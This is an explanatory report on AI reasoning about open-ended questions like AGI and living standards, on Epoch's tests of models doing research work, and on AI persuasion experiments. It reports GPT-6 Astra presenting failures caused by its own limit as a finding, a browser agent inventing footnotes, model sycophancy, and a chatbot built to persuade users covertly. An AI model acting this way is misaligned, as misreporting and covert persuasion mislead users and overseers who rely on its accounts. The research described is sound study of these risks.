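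ACCoRD has almost 14,000 consistency rules of 18 types. Models wrote all of them, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked themselves. Cooper and colleagues argue that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, people shouldn't by default trust its reasoning on them. But consistency isn't enough to justify trust. A model that answered 50% to everything would never break the rule about A and B, but its answers would be useless. A model can also answer neutrally worded questions consistently and still change its answers when the wording is loaded, as models often did in the experiments on political framing.

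### What the index leaves out

The LMCA score depends heavily on one person's judgement. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and more than half have no other rating. If Cooper has a blind spot, a model that reasons better there will lose points. Independent ratings from several experts suggest that this isn't a huge problem, but they cover only a small part of the dataset, and researchers who work together may share blind spots.

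A model could also score well without understanding the arguments. When Cooper and colleagues first described the dataset, they warned that critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, and that long critiques written by the researchers were almost always strong. A model that had learned to recognise the researchers' style could guess many of the ratings from it. That would not help it judge an essay on AGI, especially one written by another model.

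LMCA's topics are another reason for caution, because they include some politics and a lot of AI risk, while most of what makes the AGI question difficult is applied economics, such as how quickly investors build more machines or what happens to rents. Anthropic also collaborated on the index, and its model scored highest. There is no sign that this affected the scores, but a version made by people with no connection to an AI company would be more convincing.

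The index measures how well models judge arguments supplied to them. For anyone who wants an essay, its biggest omission is a test of how well models write their own arguments. Cooper and colleagues have a method for testing this, in which one model writes a new critique of a position and another rates it after seeing three critiques of the same position with the experts' ratings. They say these ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add the test to the index.

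Recognising a good objection is a different skill from thinking of one, and the difference could matter a lot because a reader who asks for an essay depends on the model to think of the objections. None of the models in Opper's panels objected to the assumption that people would have nothing left to contribute economically, though the same models might well have called that objection excellent if they had been shown it.

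### Three tasks from a researcher's job

Some tests try to have models do the whole job. One is OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that AI's economic effects stayed muted. Benchmark designers need tasks they can grade quickly and repeatedly, so they tend to choose tidy ones.

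In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tested AI on three tasks from his own work. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get AI to do it, then judged whether he would use the result. He used none of the results.

One task was close to the subject of AGI and living standards. Ho asked Claude Code to build a working copy of GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation, from the published paper and the original website, where visitors can adjust more than forty parameters and see the effect on growth. The copy looked impressive, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. In particular, it showed much less growth in world output. Ho spotted this because he could compare the copy with the original. If somebody asked an AI to build a new model of the economy after AGI, the graphs would look just as professional, but there would be no original to compare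 them with.

For another task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho supplied the questions, the results and examples of Epoch's style. The draft had no graphs and left out some of the questions. The model also suggested that forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test because cybersecurity had received less public attention than coding or mathematics. Ho could find no justification for this. He gave the model about forty comments over two rounds, but the revisions solved some problems and created others, and he decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

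That unsupported explanation is probably the most relevant failure for an essay on AGI. It is a plausible guess about why something happened, written in the same tone as the facts around it. An essay about a future economy consists largely of such explanations, and a reader can't check them against survey results.

The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. This was mostly a failure to operate a computer and has little to do with reasoning.

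Ho was the only judge, and he had written the original article himself, so he may have been hard to please. His forecasts were fairly optimistic about AI. He gave AI an even chance of building the interface to his standard by about the end of 2027, and of writing the article by late 2028 or early 2029, even though he found the article easier to do himself.

### Epoch's tests in October and November 2026

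Epoch later turned the idea into a regular test. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

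Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

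Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They had more trouble with judgement. For example, they could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart with far too much information in it, while a human designer made a simple one.

The most instructive failure was in a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set too low a limit on how much they could write, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, when its own limit had caused them.

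An essay on AGI makes the same kind of mistake if it presents a conclusion already built into its assumptions as a discovery. An experienced economist would check for this, much as an experienced researcher would have wondered why a fifth of the runs were blank.

Two features of the test make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Human researchers rarely finish a piece in one attempt, and Ho says he usually gets a lot of helpful comments on his drafts. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, so the average excludes it. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

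A new round of tests in November included stronger models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two and four others. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's general index at the time. So a model can lead the benchmarks and still produce analysis that a research organisation wouldn't publish.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, was more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. He told it to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and designed a newsletter to tell equipment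 sellers about upcoming water and park projects. Mollick would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students after a semester's work. But he stopped before the business opened, so he knows only that the plan is plausible. Fable estimated the plan's chance of success at 20–40%.

Mollick also asked Fable for a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major factual errors and thought the site would have taken people months to make, but its judgement was weaker. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, Fable wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about the poem. It fixed this within minutes after Mollick complained, but it hadn't noticed the problem itself. Most people who ask about AGI and living standards know less about economics than Mollick does about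 teaching, so they may not know when to complain.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), although they expect AI to keep improving quickly. Epoch's results show a gap. In the year when AI solved one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics, no model could do a research organisation's ordinary work to its usual standard. Cooper and colleagues cite a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found that agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts but were exceptionally strong where they could try many approaches and check progress easily.

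It is harder to say whether the gap is growing, because performance on open-ended work is rising too. The conceptual index has risen steadily for almost two years. The Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, has risen much more steeply. People judge whether the AI's work on each project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index first came out, and that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

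These results don't refute Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. Both kinds of performance can rise while the gap between them grows, and there is no common unit for comparing a mathematical proof with a research report. Freelance projects are also less open-ended than they may seem, because a client has written a brief and the judges can compare the AI's work with a professional's. An essay on AGI has no client who knows what a good answer would be, and no finished example to compare it with.

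The way people score open-ended work can also hide progress. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements, and a model meets each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 in only 12% of attempts. If it improves to 95% on each requirement, that rises to 36%, and at 99% it reaches 82%. Somebody who counts only the reports that meet all 20 might see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump, although the model had been improving all along. Hong and colleagues similarly expect AI to take over tasks one at a time, as it reaches the standard for each.

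How long the gap lasts depends on what causes it. One explanation is the lack of feedback, which, as Epoch AI notes, makes it hard for companies to improve a model's writing step by step. Another is that companies have far more to gain financially from automating code. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives about $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing. If money is the main reason, the gap could shrink quickly once companies turn to other work, but if it's the lack of feedback, more investment won't be enough unless someone finds a way to tell models which arguments are good.

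Expert ratings like those in LMCA could provide some of that feedback, and Cooper and colleagues built their tests because they want models to get better at conceptual reasoning. But a developer who trained a model to match the ratings would be treating Emery Cooper's judgement as the correct answer. The model's LMCA score would rise whether it learned to reason better or just learned what Cooper likes.

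## How persuasive is AI argument in experiments?

A badly reasoned essay can still persuade people. Researchers have measured how much AI arguments change people's views, mostly on political questions. In the strongest recent experiments, about 15 minutes of text conversation with a leading model shifted people's agreement by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale, more than champion debaters did. Short written messages had a smaller effect, and most of the conversations' effect disappeared within months. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on whether AGI will make people poor or rich, so applying these results to that question is an inference.

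### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know how well a model can argue for the statement "Governments should pay every adult a basic income once AI does most jobs". They ask 3,000 people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. They randomly assign each person to talk to a model that argues for the statement, a human who argues for it, or a model that chats about travel.

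| Conversation | Average before | Average after | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI argues for the statement | 42 | 56 | 56 − 43 = 13 |
| Human argues for the statement | 42 | 50 | 50 − 43 = 7 |
| AI chats about travel (control) | 42 | 43 | |

The control group rose by one point without hearing any argument, perhaps because the first survey got people thinking. Subtracting that point from the AI group's 14-point rise leaves an effect of 13 points, which is 6 more than the human's.

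Asking for people's views beforehand makes these estimates more precise, because much of the variation in their later answers comes from people starting with different views. If the later answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 1,000 people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups extends about 2.2 points either way. If the first answers account for three quarters of the variance in the later ones, adjusting for them shrinks that margin to about 1.1 points.

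An effect of 13 points is an average shift in people's views, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 13 points, or a quarter of them by 52 and the rest not at all. The average also depends on which participants the researchers include, because people who already agree have little room to move. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found an average effect of 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among those who had disagreed at first. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the minimum wage and immigration, the chatbot always argues against the participant's existing view, so the effects will look larger than effects averaged over everyone, even if the models are no more persuasive.

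### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, after publishing their plans for each. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people whose views or donations the persuaders tried to change. The first three were about attitudes to ten UK policies, such as raising the state pension age. The researchers told several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to argue with facts and evidence. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

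The researchers worked hard to find strong human opponents. They began with ordinary online workers, then held a four-round tournament among 1,154 others and invited roughly the most persuasive tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policies themselves, had eight paid hours on average to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Finally, the researchers hired canvassers from a UK fundraising firm at £140 an hour. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations in their career.

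| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points (95% interval) | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
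| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Adding the last two columns gives the AI's effect, which was 13 to 14 points in the comparison with each group. Skill clearly helps people persuade, since the debaters had almost twice the effect of ordinary workers. But their effect was still only about two thirds of the AI's.

A few people might be far more persuasive than average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, four points behind the AI. Their method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average to allow for luck, which makes it harder for anyone to stand out. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but about 16 would have been by chance if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI.

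The AI also led on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Of those who opposed a policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

These results don't show that AI would beat every human in every setting. The persuaders and their targets were strangers typing to each other, and the humans couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. A friend, or a politician speaking in person, might do better. The canvassers may also have gained their experience in conversations that weren't typed.

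### Facts, delivered quickly

After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how much each had persuaded the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point.

With coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, an increase from about three to between four and five. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

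The AI's replies had averaged 294 words and begun almost instantly, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers then held the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, it lost its lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted version by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5).

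A warmer or more likeable manner doesn't seem to explain the AI's advantage. Slowing the AI down lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their feeling of being understood fell by only 7 points, and they found the slower AI more human. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same) accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect.

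The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support the same conclusion. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, more than 42,000 people in the UK took part, and the researchers randomly varied the strategy they told the models to use. Models told to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the person's moral values did worse than those given the simple instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Each extra factual claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points, whether or not the claims were accurate.

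Still, the number of claims can't fully explain the results. The coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation and the slowed AI made about twelve, yet they tied. The debaters may have chosen better facts or used them at better moments. Slowing the AI also changed several things at once, and some participants may have disliked waiting a minute and a half for two or three sentences. The experiments are good evidence that speed and length gave the AI its lead, but weaker evidence that facts persuaded people, rather than the impression of a knowledgeable partner.

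On a question like AGI and living standards, an essay with twenty statistics about past automation may impress a reader even if its conclusion depends on something none of them measures, such as whether governments will redistribute after AGI.

### From opinions to money

People can say they have changed their mind without acting differently, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to explain, with concrete facts, what a donation would achieve.

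In an earlier version of the paper, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control group and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, a lead of 10.8 pence for the AI (interval 6.4 to 15.1). In the current version, the lead is 14.7 pence. The AI raised donations more than the canvassers in both versions, but the size of the change is a reason not to treat the exact figure as settled.

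Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than changing careers or selling a house because of a forecast about AGI. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were unrelated, so a model that makes someone much more worried about their job won't necessarily get them to do anything about it.

### Why earlier comparisons came out even

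A year ago, the evidence seemed to suggest that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI was more persuasive than humans by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a lead of half a point, and the data are consistent with AI being anywhere from about one point behind to two points ahead.

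The results behind this average differed a lot, and about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies, not chance. Hölbling and colleagues tested three possible causes: the model, whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message, and the topic. None made a significant difference alone, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation. In the combined analysis, conversations did much better than single messages, and health topics did better than politics.

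That 82% is less informative than it looks because the statistical model estimated six numbers from only twelve results, so it could fit them closely by chance, as the researchers warn. Some of its estimates are odd. It estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are more persuasive than GPT-4, and that a single message is half a standard deviation less persuasive than a conversation, which would be about 12 points on the same scale. The model's baseline is a conversation with GPT-4 about health, which none of the seven studies included.

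Experiments that vary one factor at random are a better guide to how much each factor matters. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 tests, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 8.6 points and the March 2025 version had an effect of 11.8. The two were thought to be the same size, so the difference probably comes from the training OpenAI gave them after they had learned to predict text. By comparison, using ten times as much computing power to train a model was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points. AI's lead also depended on the topic, and varied by more than six points across the ten UK policies in the 2026 experiments.

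The meta-analysis differs from the 2026 results partly because it includes older models. Five of its twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven used a single message, so the model's speed gave it no advantage. The human arguments also varied. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis, used a 30-second video as the human argument for a higher minimum wage.

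*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), one of the more demanding comparisons in the meta-analysis, tested AI against human persuaders who earned money for succeeding. The researchers paid participants to answer ten quiz questions with two options each, while a persuader argued for a randomly chosen answer. If persuaders had no influence, participants would choose that answer about 50% of the time. They chose it 59.9% of the time with human persuaders and 67.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (4.7 to 10.6). A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly better than the humans overall, so the result depended on the model even when the task stayed nearly the same.

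Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 from the human persuaders. It also used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often. In a statistical analysis, this accounted for part of its lead, so confident wording may help in addition to information. But confident wording alone isn't enough, since DeepSeek used such words even more often and was less persuasive.

Elections are a harder test, because most voters already have firm views about the candidates. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by David Rand and colleagues before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, 2,306 people stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them. The chatbot slightly strengthened the preferences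 of people who already agreed with it and had a larger effect on people who disagreed. Arguments about policy persuaded people more than arguments about personality.

The effect on American voters was modest. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) covers these experiments and the 2025 work on UK policies, and reports shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters in many cases. Few people have heard as much about the economics of AGI as American voters had heard about Donald Trump, so opinions about AGI are probably easier to change.

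### A single essay

People who ask a model about AGI and living standards usually get a finished piece of text, at least at first. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments provide the best evidence on how persuasive such text is compared with a conversation. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking to the model.

Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and conversation with GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points (52%) more persuasive. These figures imply that the message had an effect of about 7 points with either model, around two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

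An essay on AGI might be five times as long, and it isn't clear whether that would make it more persuasive. It could include many more facts, but readers could also skim it, whereas people in a conversation have to read each message to answer it. The experiments on written text haven't tested the effect of such length. In the single-message studies that Hölbling and colleagues included, no message was longer than 500 words. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) had a much larger sample of 7,996 readers, who rated their views before and after each text, but the texts were single paragraphs.

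AI may also have less of an advantage over human writers in essays than in conversations, because a columnist with a week to write can put thirty statistics into an article, while a debater with 95 seconds to reply can't look up ten. If the AI's advantage came from speed, a good human essay on AGI should be about as persuasive as a good AI one. The meta-analysis is compatible with this, although most of its written messages came from models that are now very old. If human and AI essays are about equally persuasive, AI mainly makes it easier for readers to get an essay for whichever conclusion they ask for.

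The reader can also turn the essay into a conversation by typing a question underneath it. If the results on UK policies carry over, this makes the model more persuasive, because it can answer the particular doubt that kept the reader from agreeing.

### Arguing back

Many people don't raise their doubts with a chatbot. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. It always argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

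The reason seems to be that people don't expect to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said that it couldn't hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. When a friend says that evening exercise is better, it's natural to object, partly to win the friend over. That motive is weaker with an AI, so people may not look for objections and may miss good ones.

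This belief about AI is largely mistaken, since models are often sycophantic. If a reader objected to an essay predicting mass poverty, the model might well back down, which could at least make the reader wonder how firmly the evidence supported the essay.

It's less clear how much people's tendency to argue less with an AI adds to its persuasiveness in practice. The results apply best to conversations on low-stakes subjects, and people may argue harder about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues found their large effects without telling people that they were talking to an AI, so those effects don't depend on people knowing it. If Tomaino is right, the same models could be somewhat more persuasive in ordinary use, where people do know. Whether people also argue less in their heads when they read an AI-written essay is a separate question, and it matters for AGI because an essay's readers can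 only object silently.

### Views about AI, jobs and redistribution

The closest experiment to the AGI question is *DeliberationBench* (2026), in which six of the twelve topics concern relations between people and AI chatbots. Participants rate a set of policy proposals, discuss them with a model, and rate them again. The researchers compare the changes with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public learned about an issue and discussed it with one another. Most persuasion experiments lack such a standard. A model's influence is less worrying if it moves people in the same direction as a well-informed public discussion would.

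Talking to a capable chatbot can itself change what people think about chatbots, which is a problem for any experiment on AGI. *DeliberationBench* also accounts for this by having its control group talk to the same kind of model about travel. Similarly, a brilliant AI-written essay predicting that AI will replace office workers is itself evidence for the prediction, so some of the change in readers' views might come from the essay's quality and not its argument. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a control group an equally impressive AI-written essay on another subject.

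The evidence on economic policy is more direct. One of the ten policies in the 2026 experiments was a redistributive one, abolishing the UK's two-child benefit cap even if welfare spending rises, and AI beat the human persuaders on it too. AGI is less familiar than a benefit cap, whose costs are known, and AI's lead tends to be larger when people know less about an issue. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the lead at 7.0 points for someone whose knowledge of the issue is at the 25th percentile (lower than about three quarters of participants) and 5.4 points for someone at the 75th.

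A reasonable guess is that a conversation about AGI would shift people's views at least as much as one about a typical UK policy, and that a short essay would shift them somewhat less. This guess could be wrong, because people who fear for their own jobs might hold on to their views more tightly than people discussing historic objects in museums, which was another of the ten topics.

### How long the effect lasts

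Much of the effect wears off within weeks. In the election experiments, about a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. In the 2025 experiments on UK policies, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their four experiments to answer the same questions again. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effects had also shrunk substantially, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. The researchers hadn't planned this survey in advance, and the people who responded may differ from those who didn't, so the 1.9-point estimate is less reliable than the original ones.

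On these figures, someone who rated "AGI will make most people poor" at 42 might rate it 55 just after talking to a persuasive model and 44 by the following year. The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. It shrank by about 60% in the first month of the 2025 experiments. If it had kept shrinking at that monthly rate, only about 1% would have been left after five months, but about 15% remained in the later survey. This comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues, but it suggests that a small part of the change may last.

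In one experiment, the effects of AI persuasion grew over time. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot that tried to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. Their judgements shifted by a large amount, 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shifts had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. With so few participants, this result deserves much less weight than the large experiments in which effects shrank. Persuasion may also last longer for moral judgements than for opinions about policy. If so, conversations could have their most lasting effects on the parts of the AGI question that concern values, such as whether a rich economy with a few owners counts as abundance.

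All of these follow-ups measure what remains after brief persuasion. People can keep returning to a chatbot, and researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. They could also weaken it. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each further question, mostly because people became harder to talk into wrong answers. But people taking the quiz could sometimes tell that Claude was wrong, while readers of essays about life after AGI can rarely tell whether the essays are wrong.

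## Does AI argument change minds in ordinary use?

People in persuasion experiments have agreed to discuss a subject that researchers picked, usually with a chatbot instructed to argue. Ordinary users mostly want help with something else. In a field experiment covering eight weeks of everyday chatbot use, arguments slipped into the chatbot's answers had almost no effect, while a single open attempt at persuasion had a large effect.

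### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in a preregistered experiment. The first group used a custom chatbot that argued against each user's earlier view on one economic policy whenever it came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

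| | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Equivalent shift on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the stealth effect would be roughly 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations, depending on how well people's first answers predict their later ones. The true effect could therefore be zero. Even at the top of that range, it would be about a third of the effect of the open conversation.

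Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. That seems right for elections, but the tiny average shift could have two different causes. If the policy came up for only one user in ten, and each of those users moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the average shift would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla measured. If the policy came up for everyone, the arguments barely moved people. Public opinion hardly changes in either case, but the result should reassure somebody reading an AI's argument about AGI only if the policy came up often.

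The timing may also exaggerate the contrast. The open conversation came last, so its effect probably had less time to fade than the effects of arguments from the early weeks.

### How often people ask about politics and the economy

Chat logs suggest that any particular policy rarely comes up in conversations with AI. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify the user messages in 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. Political content appeared in 3.3% of conversations with public ChatGPT services, 3.9% of those on a site for comparing models, and 18.7% of those that users chose to share by link. None of these collections represents all users, and the definition of politics was broad enough to include help with government forms.

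At the 3.3% rate, someone who had 100 conversations in eight weeks would have about three political ones. Fewer than a fifth of the political conversations in that collection were mainly about policy or legislation, so that person would average less than one conversation about any policy. Kalla's participants may have talked about politics more than this, and a chatbot could use a question about rent to bring up housing policy. Still, the rarity of the topic could plausibly explain much of the result.

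When people do bring up politics, they seldom want an argument. Zu found that 64.7% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, while 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued. Most of the rest involved writing or processing documents. In the ChatGPT collection, users stated a view in only 8.2% of political conversations, so a sycophantic model would often have no stated opinion to agree with. Politics came up in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more.

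Even a small share of chatbot use can mean many political questions. Zu cites OpenAI's figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. If 3% were political, that would be 540 million, although Zu's percentages are for conversations and may not apply to messages. In France, looking for information is the main use of generative AI, according to a 2026 survey cited in Badouard's *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* ("AI, tell me who to vote for", 2026).

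Questions about the economy are often personal. For *What Would Jeeves Do?* (2026), Gorodnichenko and Heil surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July and randomly chose some to talk to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back.

This advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But it left their uncertainty, their explanations of inflation and their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. AI can therefore influence what people do about an economic forecast without changing how they think the economy works. Someone who asks how AGI will affect wages may mainly want to know whether to retrain or save more, and may act on that advice without being convinced by the economics.

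### From the laboratory to real life

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* separates two steps in persuasion, receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory experiments mostly measure acceptance because participants are almost certain to receive the message, while most people outside the laboratory never receive it.

One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies, and between 170 and 340 people would stay that long. If all 1,700 moved by 13 points out of 100, as people did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average shift across the 100,000 would be 0.22 points.

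Few people seem to want to talk about politics with an AI. Only 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to, according to *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese news site Huxiu on a *Science* feature about AI persuasion.

People also choose whom to listen to. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most research on AI persuasion forces exposure on participants and ignores whether they consider AI campaigning legitimate. Outside a study, voters who consider it illegitimate can block the number. Badouard notes that since the work of Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s, sociologists have repeatedly found that the media influence people mostly indirectly, through discussion with those around them, which is an older reason to expect small effects.

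People who do listen will also hear from the other side. If two campaigns reach the same voters with equally good chatbots, much of the effect should cancel out. The remaining effect also fades with time. In the longest follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 15% of the effect was left after five to ten months, which would reduce the 0.22 points to 0.03.

The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign saves by using AI. Simon cites *Framework*'s estimate that, with that cost included, AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of 25–52% would be useful to a campaign, but it is small given that AI makes the argument itself almost free.

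### Is real-world persuasion missing?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were superhuman at persuasion, we should see the effects by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. In the midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90% of that, so effective ads should have helped them beat their polls. Instead, Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races.

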